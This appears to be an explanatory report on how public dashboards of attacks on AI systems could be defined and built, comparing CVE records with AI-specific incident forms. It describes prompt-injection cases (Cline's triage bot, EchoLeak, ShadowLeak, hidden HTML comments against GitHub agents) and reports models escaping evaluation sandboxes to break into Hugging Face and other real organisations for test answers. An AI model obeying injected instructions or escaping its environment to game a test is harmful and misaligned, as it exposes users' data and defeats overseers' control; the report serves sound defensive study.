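# Public dashboards of attacks on AI systems: what they could show and how they could be built

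## What counts as an attack on an AI system, and who records such attacks now

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it leak information, fail or misbehave, whether through its model, its data, its inputs or the software around it. The target might be a spam filter, a car's vision system, a chatbot or an AI agent. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. Researchers have studied such attacks for well over a decade, but nobody keeps a full public count of them.

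Several groups keep incident databases, which are collections of separate event records, each with an identifier and sources. A dashboard is a public page that turns records or measurements into counts, rates and trends, so a reader could see, for instance, whether attacks on AI agents rose last quarter. Its builders first have to decide what to count, which greatly affects the numbers.

### The main kinds of attack

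Security specialists usually sort attacks by what they damage. Confidentiality means that information stays with the people authorised to have it, integrity that data and outputs are accurate and complete, and availability that the system works when an authorised user needs it. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, apply this scheme to AI, and most of the common attacks fit it:

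- Evasion: the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it, for example by changing a malicious file until an AI malware detector passes it as harmless.
- Data poisoning: the attacker tampers with the examples or labels a model learns from, so that it performs badly or carries a hidden flaw the attacker can use later.
- Model theft: the attacker copies a model without the owner's consent, either by sending it many queries and training a new model on the answers or by copying the file itself.
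- Extraction of training data: the attacker finds an input that makes a model repeat confidential material from its training.
- Direct prompt injection: a user types instructions meant to override the ones the developer gave the model.
- Indirect prompt injection: the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI system reads and may obey. The attacker needs no access to the system itself, only to something it will read.
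- Supply-chain compromise: the attacker plants malicious code or a tampered model among the libraries and ready-made models that other people build on.

The boundaries of this list are unclear. Someone who copies a model file from a badly secured server has stolen a model without exploiting any weakness specific to AI. Bieringer and colleagues note that practitioners tend not to distinguish this from theft by query, because the damage, a leaked model, is the same. A count of attacks would include both thefts if it classified them by target, but only theft by query if it classified them by method.

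Motive can also make attacks hard to classify. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. It had sent them to combat abuse of its services, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company deliberately tried to make other people's AI systems leak information, so this was an attack by the definition above, even if its purpose was defensive. A database editor who left it out would have to start judging motives, and most records of attacks contain little information about them.

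### Attacks on AI, attacks using AI, and AI acting unprompted

News coverage tends to put different kinds of events under a heading like "AI attack". In February 2026, someone attacked an AI system that the company behind Cline, an AI coding assistant, used to sort incoming bug reports. The attacker tricked that system and then published an unauthorised version of Cline.

*First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a breach that Spain's data protection agency disclosed in September 2026, in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, searched for vulnerabilities and then accessed personal data. This was an attack using AI rather than an attack on an AI system, because the agent was the tool and the target was ordinary personal data. Muncaster (2026) covered the same breach under the title *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, which could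 describe either an agent following a criminal's orders or one acting by itself.

Agents sometimes act by themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their closed test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them from its production database. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems, and Anthropic (2026) later added a fourth.

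(It would be a little too strong to say that nobody told these models to attack. The testers had told them to break into something. What nobody had told them to do was break into these particular organisations, and in Anthropic's three original cases the prompt had wrongly assured the model that it had no internet access.)

The models in the Hugging Face case attacked servers and a database, and they did not make any of the company's AI systems leak or misbehave. The case is easy to misclassify as an attack on an AI system because Hugging Face is an AI company. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) treats the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as incidents that an AI caused and separates them from attacks on agents, which are the paper's subject. This separation matters in practice. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email wants to know how often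 outsiders hijack such agents, and it could not learn that from a total that included Spanish data theft and runaway test models.

### One weakness, several attempts, one incident

Even among attacks on AI systems, the count for a single case depends on whether one counts vulnerabilities, attempts or incidents. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. An attempt is an observed effort to carry out an attack, successful or not. An incident is an event in which something went wrong for someone. The Cline case includes all three, and the timing of its events is known almost to the minute.

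On 21 December 2025 Cline set up an automated helper on GitHub, where it keeps its code, that used Anthropic's Claude to read and sort bug reports. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could file a report and Claude could run commands, so instructions in a report's title could get Claude to run an attacker's code. That code could then tamper with stored files used by Cline's nightly release process to reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software. The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan went public on 9 February, and then removed the helper within half an hour.

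By then, someone else had already tried the attack. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the sequence from public archives of GitHub activity. On 28 January an unknown account filed a report with injected instructions in its title and closed it about five minutes later. By 31 January the same account had opened and closed several more test reports. Bargury thinks the intruder copied the method from a public test copy of the project where Khan had been testing it. When Cline cleaned up in February, it deleted the wrong publishing credential and left the exposed one working. On 17 February an intruder used that credential to release a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate, legitimate AI agent, on users' machines. The release stayed up for about eight hours.

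The number and date of attacks in this affair depend on what is counted. There was one vulnerability, one incident and several attempts, excluding Khan's own experiments, which were not attacks on Cline. The vulnerability dates from December, or from January if dated by the private report, or February if dated by publication. The attempts date from the end of January and the incident from the middle of February. A monthly chart could therefore accurately place the affair in December, January or February.

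Other counts are also defensible. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* groups five reports under one incident, so a count of reports would be five. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) gives about 4,000 downloads of the altered version, but the number of downloads can differ from the number of machines because security companies' automatic scanners also download new packages. Counting "one vulnerability" is a simplification too, because the intruder needed the injectable helper, the shared storage and the credential that Cline failed to revoke. Bieringer and colleagues allow for this by linking each vulnerability to as many incidents as it led to, and each incident to all the vulnerabilities it drew on.

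In other cases the numbers differ much more. The security company VulnCheck runs decoy servers that record attacks. On those imitating Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, it has seen more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three known vulnerabilities, but none counts as an incident because the targets were decoys. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported under the headline word "attacks" that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. These were demonstrations, not break-ins at companies, so they belong in a count of vulnerabilities.

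The international standard that Pustozerova and colleagues follow defines an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal something of value, or to gain or make unauthorised use of it. Under this definition, a failed attempt is also an attack. A dashboard with the single heading "attacks" could therefore show any of the figures above.

### When a compromise becomes an incident

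Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident more exactly, as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. Their list of harms, taken from the OECD, covers injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

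The harm condition usefully excludes from the total the 15,000 hits on VulnCheck's decoys, laboratory demonstrations, and the constant failed attempts that any system on the internet receives. But it also excludes near misses, where an attacker takes over an AI system and, through luck or lack of interest, does nothing with it. A near miss is nearly as useful as a disaster for learning how such systems fail. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the reporting duty in the European Union's AI Act has the same gap, because a compromise must be reported only if it leads to harm.

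The Cline case barely qualifies as an incident. The company says that the added software was benign, that nobody accessed user data, and that the impact on users was low. Bargury disputes the low rating because the intruder could publish anything under Cline's name. The AI Incident Database lists Cline, its users and software developers as allegedly harmed. Counting the case as an incident depends on treating unwanted software on other people's machines as harm to property. That seems reasonable, but a stricter editor could disagree and record no incident. The older definition from general cybersecurity, which Bieringer and colleagues also cite, would avoid the argument because it counts any event that *potentially* jeopardises a system as an incident. However, it would also make the category much larger and vaguer.

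The two-part definition does not mention an attacker. A medical model that gives harmful answers about a disease missing from its training data could meet both conditions without anyone intending it, so the accompanying reporting form has a separate question about intent. A dashboard of attacks would need the answer to that question as well as the definition.

### Who keeps records now

Ordinary software has had a shared public list of vulnerabilities since 1999. This is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, whose entries (CVE records) each give one software vulnerability a unique public identifier. For AI there is a scatter of separate projects; *FLARE-AI* (2026) calls the efforts to catalogue AI vulnerabilities and incidents "fragmented". When Bieringer and colleagues updated their paper they surveyed nine collections, with entry numbers as of 25 June 2025:

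| Collection | Run by | Entries | Where the entries come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Intergovernmental body | over 4,500 | Media, research papers |
| AIRD | Industry | over 2,000 | Submissions |
| huntr | Industry | over 1,500 | Submissions |
| AI Incident Database | Non-profit | over 1,000 | Media, research papers |
| Deepfake DB | Academia | 200 | Media |
| AVID | Non-profit | 53 | Media, research papers |
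| LVE | Academia | 36 | Media, research papers, submissions |
| Grosse et al. | Academia | 32 | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE case studies | Government | 31 | Media, research papers |

The column adds up to more than 9,300 entries, but that total is misleading because the collections record different things. Only AIRD is limited to AI security. The two largest news-based collections also include biased decisions, accidents and other harms that involve no attacker, the Deepfake DB consists of attacks that use AI, and huntr collects security flaws in software. Some collections link to one another, so the same case can appear twice.

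The sources in the last column matter as much as the numbers, because most of the attacks the public can look up are ones that outsiders noticed. Six of the nine collections draw on media reports, and five of those also draw on research papers, so an attack enters them only after a journalist or researcher has taken an interest. Three accept direct submissions, but some of these come from people whom a company pays to find flaws, not from victims. The set by Grosse and colleagues, with 32 entries, is the only one to use anonymous reports, which might suit a company unwilling to admit publicly that somebody had fooled its AI system.

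Some of these figures have since changed. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports. The paper also found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on the website of AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, with no reports from 2024.

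People who want a better record disagree about how to get one, and they have proposed five main approaches. The first is to record AI flaws in the existing software vulnerability system, which already has identifiers, trained staff and users who check it every day. Bieringer and colleagues are among those who think this cannot work and that AI needs its own records, designed around models, data and prompts. Others want organisations to share what they know in confidence, arguing that a victim will tell trusted peers things it would never publish. A fourth group wants the law to require companies to report attacks, arguing that they will otherwise keep quiet about their worst cases. Finally, some researchers propose measuring attacks directly instead of relying on reports, by searching the web for hidden instructions and setting up decoy servers to see who attacks them.

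## The case for using the existing software vulnerability system

A deployed AI system is mostly ordinary software. A web server takes the user's request, other code fetches documents and passes them to a model, and more code acts on what the model returns. People who favour the existing vulnerability system think attackers mostly get in through this surrounding software. If so, the flaws attackers use belong in the CVE list, where security teams already look for vulnerabilities.

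The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that CVE records should generally describe applications and frameworks, not the models themselves. It sorts most CVEs proposed for models into three groups. Some describe flaws in the software that wraps or serves the model, such as insecure handling of login sessions, which the CVE list already covers. Others concern tampered model files or poisoned training data, which NVIDIA would leave to tools for checking supply chains. A third group describes statistical behaviour, such as a model's tendency to memorise its training data. NVIDIA does not consider this a vulnerability and expects application developers to guard against it. NVIDIA also publishes models, so it has an interest in keeping them off the list. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the list, record a similar view from its AI working group, which traced most problems to the software that uses a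 model and few to the model itself.

That claim is about where flaws are, and attackers might still prefer the rarer kind. But those who attacked VulnCheck's Langflow decoys were exploiting known flaws in an ordinary web application used for building AI.

The second reason to use the existing system is that companies already check it. They run scanners that compare their installed software with CVE records and flag any match, so these scanners can pick up an AI flaw with a CVE record without anyone changing their habits. If the flaw is listed only in a new database, it reaches only the people who have heard of that database.

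### Why software has a common list

Software security once had many separate databases, as AI security does now. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, described the trouble this caused when MITRE, a non-profit that does technical work for the US government, tried to combine the output of several security tools. One flaw, discovered in 1991, let intruders into a file-sharing system called NFS if they guessed file identifiers. One tool listed it as "nfs-guess" and another as "NFS file handle guessing check", while an official advisory covered it together with other flaws under a title about software patches. Somebody had to read all the descriptions to work out that they referred to the same flaw.

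Mann and Christey also could not tell how many NFS flaws there were. One scanner had 13 tests for NFS problems, all citing the same six advisories, while a search of one database returned 20 results and a search of another returned four.

They proposed a public list with one standard name for each flaw, which other databases could use as a "logical bridge". They left out any scheme for classifying flaws because they thought agreement on one would take too long. They pointed out that chemists had a list of 33 elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev published the periodic table. The list of flaws opened in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*.

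Both arguments carry over to AI fairly well. Bieringer and colleagues surveyed nine collections. Linking every pair directly would take 36 mappings, each needing upkeep, whereas linking each collection to a common list would take nine. People can also start a list of names before they agree on exactly what counts as prompt injection.

### How a flaw becomes an entry

Numbering authorities, often the companies that make the software, now assign identifiers to flaws and write the records, work that MITRE once did alone. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an authority should assign an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the vulnerability is or will be public, and the product falls within its remit.

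The authority with the closest remit, usually the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root must get another authority to assign the identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. Under these rules, a reluctant supplier can delay an identifier for a public flaw by about six days.

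The finished record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe the flaw in prose, and link to at least one public source. It does not have to include whether anyone has exploited the flaw or who was harmed.

Other organisations then add to the record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the National Vulnerability Database, or NVD, which copies every CVE record and enriches some of them with details that help defenders decide what to fix first. (Until April 2026 it aimed to enrich all of them, as NIST (2026) explained when it cut back.) The main additions are:

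- A severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can strike over a network and how badly confidentiality would suffer, and a published formula turns the answers into a number.
- A weakness type from a catalogue called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which names the general kind of mistake behind the flaw.
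- A product name in a standard format that scanners can match against a company's inventory.

None of these is a measure of attacks, and a flaw that scores 10 may never be exploited. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) therefore keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy such as an update. The evidence has to show that an attacker ran an exploit against a system without its owner's permission. An attacker's failed attempt can qualify, but scanning for vulnerable machines and researchers' demonstrations do not.

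Defenders can also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, runs the system, and a statistical model trained on past exploitation updates the estimates every day. Each estimate is about the flaw in general, and a company that does not run the software can ignore it.

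### EchoLeak: a flaw in a hosted assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. In 2025 the security company Aim Security found EchoLeak, a way to steal data through Copilot. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the steps. The attacker sends the victim an email containing instructions. Copilot retrieves the email along with other material and follows the instructions, which tell it to fetch more company data and encode it in an outgoing request the attacker can see. The victim does not have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known exploitation against customers.

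(The subtitle of *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. Here that means a demonstration by researchers on a real product.)

Microsoft, a numbering authority, assigned the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the record, which has a severity score of 9.3 and a one-sentence description attributing the leak to "Ai command injection". According to the record, an outsider with no account could have extracted confidential information over a network. The copy omits the email, the hidden instructions, the route by which the data left and the number of customers exposed. Its field for affected versions contains only a dash.

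The NVD gave the same flaw 7.5, probably because it treated the assistant and the mailbox it reads as one component, while Microsoft treated them as two. Microsoft's answers produce 4.72 for impact and 3.89 for ease of exploitation. Because Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component, the formula multiplies the total by 1.08, which gives 9.3 after rounding up. With the same score for ease of exploitation, the formula gives 7.5 if the damage stays within the component and affects only confidentiality. Scorers have to decide where the component ends for nearly every AI agent, because agents are useful mainly for their access to other things. A dashboard that counted "critical" flaws, those scored 9 or above, would include EchoLeak under Microsoft's score but not under the NVD's.

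The classification in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) has also changed. According to its change history, the record gained its machine-readable product name on 10 July, a month after publication. In February 2026, its weakness type changed from command injection to a broader category covering injection of any kind. Neither type is specific to AI, so searching for language model flaws by weakness type would miss one of the best-known examples.

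There is little data on exploitation. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows a rating that lists exploitation as "none", but it was added within an hour of publication, when hardly anyone could have checked for exploitation. In GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the EPSS score on 16 November 2026 was 0.0717, higher than for about 94% of scored flaws. Taken literally, this is a 7% chance that attackers would exploit, within a month, a flaw that Microsoft had removed from its servers more than a year earlier. EPSS makes sense for software that thousands of companies patch at different speeds, but the estimate means very little for a service that its provider repairs once for everybody.

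### Langflow: an ordinary flaw in an AI tool

The system worked much better for CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow. Many people run Langflow on their own servers. It had a web address that accepted Python code and checked it for errors. The check ran parts of that code, and Langflow did not require a login, so an outsider could take over the server with a single request.

The record lists a severity score of 9.8 and the affected versions, which are those before 1.3.0. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 5 May 2025 as a missing authentication vulnerability. A company with a list of its software could find every vulnerable copy, see that attackers were using the flaw, and upgrade without knowing anything about AI security.

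The record does not show what the attackers wanted, or whether they touched any AI model after getting in. They may have wanted the credentials for paid AI services that such servers often hold, or just a computer to add to a network of hijacked machines. The KEV entry also does not show whether attackers broke into three servers or thirty thousand. That number hardly matters for deciding what to patch, but it matters a great deal for judging whether attacks on AI systems are rising.

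### Hosted services and flaws without a fix

Bieringer and colleagues say that adapting existing processes to AI is "doomed to fail", and EchoLeak shows one reason to worry. Most people use the strongest AI models as hosted services, which providers can change at any time, so customers have no version to look up and no patch to install. A record built around products and versions therefore seems to be of little use.

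The CVE Program's rules once supported this objection. Its older *CVE Counting Rules* included a test of whether customers controlled the software or it existed only as an online service. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, campaigned to change that test so that cloud flaws could get identifiers. The 2024 edition of the program's operational rules forbids numbering authorities to decide whether to assign an identifier based only on the type of technology, and names cloud services and AI as examples. It also requires a tag on records about products that exist only as hosted services. EchoLeak has this tag, and so does a later Copilot flaw recorded in GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025).

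Missing version numbers are also manageable, because the rules allow a record to identify an affected product by dates instead. A record could state that a hosted assistant was vulnerable from one day to another, so customers would know which period of their logs to search. Microsoft did not do this for EchoLeak, though the existing system would have allowed it.

A harder problem is that suppliers apply the rules differently. OpenAI is also a numbering authority, but its policy is generally not to reserve identifiers for flaws on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025). The policy also excludes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. In the same year as EchoLeak, researchers demonstrated a similar attack, called ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. A crafted email made the agent search the victim's Gmail and send what it found to an outside address. The request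 left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might have seen nothing in its own logs. Microsoft gave EchoLeak an identifier, but a flaw like ShadowLeak would generally get none under OpenAI's policy, so a comparison of the two companies' CVE counts would mostly reflect their different policies.

OpenAI's policy doesn't clearly break the rules. Under the rules, an authority *should* disclose a flaw and assign it an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm or if other people need to act, but "should" means only that this is recommended. A provider that has already repaired its server can argue that nobody else needs to act. But its customers may still want to know whether someone read their email before the repair.

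Some weaknesses have no clean fix. Language models, for example, cannot reliably tell the text they are supposed to process from the instructions they are supposed to follow, and no update has removed this weakness. Under the rules, authorities should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists, but it is less clear how many they should assign. Suppose a hundred assistants use the same model and are all open to prompt injection. Each assistant gets its own record if there is a secure way to use the model, but all hundred share one if there isn't. If the authority is unsure, it should assign separate records. The same weakness could therefore add one record or a hundred to the year's total, depending on whether the model can be used securely, which AI researchers still dispute.

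The rules also advise against counting a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" defence as a vulnerability, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective. A supplier could use this to keep most bypasses of its prompt-injection filters off the list. The advice is sensible for spam filters and virus scanners, because something always gets through. It makes less sense when a filter is the only protection against a stranger's email manipulating an agent with access to company files.

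### Bounties without records

The most awkward cases for this view involve software that customers do run themselves. The security researcher Aonan Guan hijacked three AI agents that work inside GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Each reads material that outsiders can write, such as the title of a proposed code change. Guan put instructions in such material, and the agents leaked credentials. For Copilot, Guan put the instructions in an HTML comment, which the agent sees but a person viewing the page does not.

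Anthropic paid $100 for the findings and GitHub paid $500, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Google paid $1,337, according to Guan's own report, which ThreatCluster reposted. None of the three companies issued a CVE identifier or a public advisory. Anthropic had rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, slightly above Microsoft's score for EchoLeak, and added a security note to its documentation. As Guan complained, people whose setup was locked to an older version might never learn that it was vulnerable, because without a CVE record their scanners had nothing to match.

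The difficulty seems to be that the companies were unsure whether prompt injection counts as a flaw in their product or just as something language models do. A lack of versions in these hosted services cannot be the reason, since at least some customers had pinned a version. Companies also sometimes put AI tools on the list. The Next Web mentions three CVE records for another Anthropic tool, which connects AI models to code repositories.

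Supporters of the existing system can reply that its rules already provide a remedy. Once Guan published in April 2026, anyone could have requested identifiers and started the 72-hour countdown. Researchers whose findings are still private can also now get identifiers more easily. Since August 2026, if a numbering authority admits that a flaw exists but chooses not to assign an identifier, the person who reported it can ask an authority of last resort to assign one, without opening a formal dispute. This should help in cases like Guan's, but only if the researcher is willing to do the paperwork after being paid.

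The catalogue of weakness types also now has an entry, CWE-1427, for products that build prompts in a way that the model fails to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. GCVE's *CWE-1427* links it to a flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, that let an attacker extract a private discussion through prompt injection. The GitLab record lists the affected versions and the releases that fixed them, so prompt injection can fit the ordinary format when a company ships software that customers install. However, guidance on the CIRCL vulnerability site warns that indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking may need a different type.

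The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and suppliers deal with flaws that affect several companies, has handled AI flaws through its usual process. In January 2024 it published a notice about LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics chips from several makers that let one program read data another had left in the chip's memory. The researchers who found it could use it to reconstruct a language model's answers. In April 2024 CERT/CC published a notice about a flaw in Keras, a framework for building AI models, that let a model file carry code that would run on the user's machine. Both flaws got CVE identifiers. This is good evidence that the existing process can handle flaws in the hardware and code around a model, even when they affect many suppliers. It is weaker evidence about prompt injection, because both flaws were defects that engineers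 could find and repair.

### What the counts can show about attacks

A CVE record shows that somebody found a weakness and reported it, and that a numbering authority accepted the report. The number of AI-related records could double because attackers are busier, but also because more researchers are looking, more companies have become numbering authorities, or companies are releasing more AI products. Even picking out the AI-related records takes judgement. For *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents to sort records into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain and those involving adversarial attacks on AI.

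The CVE Program (2026), which runs the list, published notes from an online forum in July where several speakers also warned against treating the total as a measure of risk. Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security said that CVE exists to solve a naming problem and that growth partly reflects wider participation. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence said that the number of published vulnerabilities was growing much faster than the number adversaries used. AI is likely to widen this gap because it makes flaws easier to find. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial for AI companies whose models may discover flaws faster than the existing process can handle them. The trial could add a great many records in a year even if attackers did nothing new.

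Within this system, the KEV catalog is the place to look for a trend in attacks. An entry requires evidence that a real attacker used the flaw, which better scanning by researchers does not produce by itself, so a rise in the number of AI products in the catalog would be worth taking seriously. But the catalog lists each flaw only once, so attacks on Langflow could grow tenfold without changing the total. The catalog is also a poor fit for hosted services, because an entry requires a clear remedy and customers usually have nothing to do once the provider has repaired its server.

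A flaw without a CVE identifier cannot enter the KEV catalog, however often attackers use it. The unrecorded bounties therefore matter in practice, because attackers are trying this kind of attack on real projects. Microsoft has reported prompt-injection attempts in public code repositories that use AI agents from several suppliers. In one attempt, the attacker hid the instructions in an HTML comment, as Guan did with Copilot. Where suppliers have not issued identifiers, neither the CVE list nor the KEV catalog will record such attacks.

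## The case for records designed for AI

Bieringer and colleagues don't think more CVE identifiers would solve this problem. They think AI systems fail in ways that a record of a product and its versions can't describe properly, so they have designed a longer form to record those failures.

### What a CVE record leaves out

A programmer can usually point to the code that causes a software flaw. A flaw in an AI system may come from the model's training examples, the code around the model, or its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training and uses to produce answers. It may be impossible to prove which one caused a given failure.

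Developers also often take a published model's weights, train them a little further and release the result under another name, which is how Meta's Llama models ended up in medical applications. If somebody hid a flaw in the original weights, some of the derived models might inherit it. A CVE record can list all the affected products, but it has no field for a model's parent, so somebody would first have to find out which models were derived from the flawed one.

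How much a weakness matters depends on what the system is for. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes a vision system confuse red and green. This is dangerous in a self-driving car but only a nuisance at a supermarket checkout that recognises apples. With language models, whether an attack works depends a lot on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. An attack may work against one company and fail against another that runs the same version of the same model.

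A supplier could put all this in the prose description of a CVE record. But Microsoft described EchoLeak in one sentence, and a dashboard can't easily count facts that appear only in prose.

The better argument is that records for AI should serve a different purpose from records for ordinary software. The discovery of a flaw in ordinary software is news, whereas researchers already know the main weaknesses of AI models, and these affect almost every model. For example, nearly any model that accepts inputs is open to evasion, so a list of models with that weakness would be of little use. Bieringer and colleagues would therefore record which weaknesses attackers actually use, and how. Developers can't test a model against every possible malicious input, but they could use reports of real attacks to decide which ones to try first. A dashboard of attacks needs the same information.

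They also expect a lot of reports. An attack on a model may be a single query, and there are often dozens or hundreds of ways to construct one. A company that discloses a software flaw may involve its engineers, security team, lawyers and press office, and it could not do that for every hostile prompt. The usual waiting period before publication makes less sense too, because it is meant to give the supplier time to fix the flaw, and many AI weaknesses have no fix. The proposed alternative is a "disclosure dataset", in which organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches. (A dashboard using such batches would have to date each attack by when it happened, or every release would look like a wave of attacks.)

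The surge is still a prediction. The same paper concedes that ordinary cybersecurity incidents are currently more common in practice, and NVIDIA makes the same point.

### The form and a worked example

The form consists of two linked records, one for a vulnerability and one for an incident. The vulnerability record has 17 fields in three parts:

- V1 identifies the record: its number, who reported it and for which organisation, the date, and the incidents that the vulnerability led to.
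- V2 describes the system and the weakness. It covers the model's type, version and intended use, the origin of its data, weights and code, the hardware, the system prompt, the attack method, and whether the attack targeted the model alone.
- V3 is for comments.

The incident record has 18 fields in four parts:

- I1 repeats the identifying details and lists the vulnerabilities behind the incident.
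- I2 covers the circumstances: whether the incident happened in a physical environment, the stage of the system's life, its actual use, who had access to the model and its data, what security and fail-safe measures existed, and whether somebody caused the incident on purpose.
- I3 covers the consequences: the rules broken, the harm, the effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and whether other systems might be affected.
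- I4 holds comments and links to the same or similar cases elsewhere.

Each record lists the identifiers of all the records it is linked to, so a dashboard can count vulnerabilities and incidents separately. The field for cases elsewhere is less helpful because it groups "same" and "similar" cases together, and a program that removed duplicates would need to distinguish them.

The main fields could be filled in like this for the attack on Cline's bug-sorting helper:

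| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Vulnerability record** | |
| Date | 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026 |
| Model type and version | Large language model; Anthropic's Claude, with the exact version |
| Intended use | Reading and sorting bug reports |
| System prompt | The helper's instructions, with the title of the bug report inserted |
| Attack | Indirect prompt injection, followed by tampering with stored files |
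| Did the attack target the model alone? | No, it also relied on Cline's release process |
| Caused incidents | The unauthorised release of 17 February 2026 |
| **Incident record** | |
| Date | 17 February 2026, for about eight hours |
| Associated vulnerabilities | The injectable helper, the shared storage, the credential left active |
| Lifecycle stage | Operation and monitoring |
| Access | Any GitHub user could submit text to the model |
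| Security measures | Cline deleted a publishing credential, but the wrong one |
| Attacker's intent | Deliberate |
| Resulting harm | Unwanted software on users' machines; about 4,000 downloads |
| Security impact | Integrity of the helper; confidentiality of a publishing credential |
| Generalisation | Probably affects other agents that read strangers' text and can reach credentials |
| Links | AI Incident Database, Incident 1680 |

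A reader could learn from this how the attack worked and whether a similar agent might be at risk. Each of the three associated vulnerabilities would need its own record. Two of them, the storage and the credential, are ordinary software problems, so most of the AI fields in their records would be empty. Cline also could not say much about the training data or the weights, because Anthropic made the model. Most companies that build on another company's model would have the same difficulty.

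### How consistently people fill it in

A form is useful for counting only if different people classify the same case in the same way. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 12 experts and tried the scheme on 16 incidents in a first round of coding. Three coders then tagged five incidents separately. Their agreement on the Jaccard index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71, compared with about 0.55 for ChatGPT.

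The Jaccard index is the number of tags two people have in common divided by the number of different tags they used between them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one coder tags an incident "language model", "prompt injection" and "harm to property", and another chooses "language model", "prompt injection" and "violation of rights". They have two tags in common out of four different tags used, so the index is 2/4, or 0.5, although they agreed on two of their three choices. Two coders who each applied six tags and had five in common would score 5/7, or about 0.71.

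An agreement of 0.71 is fairly good, but five incidents are too few to establish much. If one of them had been an awkward case scoring 0.35 while the other four averaged 0.71, the mean would have dropped to 0.64. Five cases also can't cover all the common kinds of attack, let alone show which of them people tend to confuse. And the index makes no allowance for chance, so coders can score well on a field with only two possible answers even if they give it little thought.

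A dashboard's total would be unaffected if the coders disagreed about the type of hardware, but it could change if they disagreed about the attacker's intent, because they would then disagree about whether the case was an attack at all. The overall mean does not show which tags they disagreed about. The ChatGPT result suggests that people should check automatic tags before anyone publishes a trend based on them, although a newer model might do better.

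### A European standard

ETSI, a European standards body, has started to standardise AI incident records. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), published in March, specifies an entry in a directory of places where such records can be found, but not the records themselves. Five of an entry's seven fields are required: the format version, the type of resource, its name, its address and a contact. The resource can be a database, a technical specification, supplementary information or another directory.

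Anyone can publish a directory, copy someone else's or keep one for a closed group, so nobody has to run a central one. Directories can also list other directories, so a program could follow the links from one to the next. ETSI took this design from GCVE, a decentralised system for numbering software vulnerabilities.

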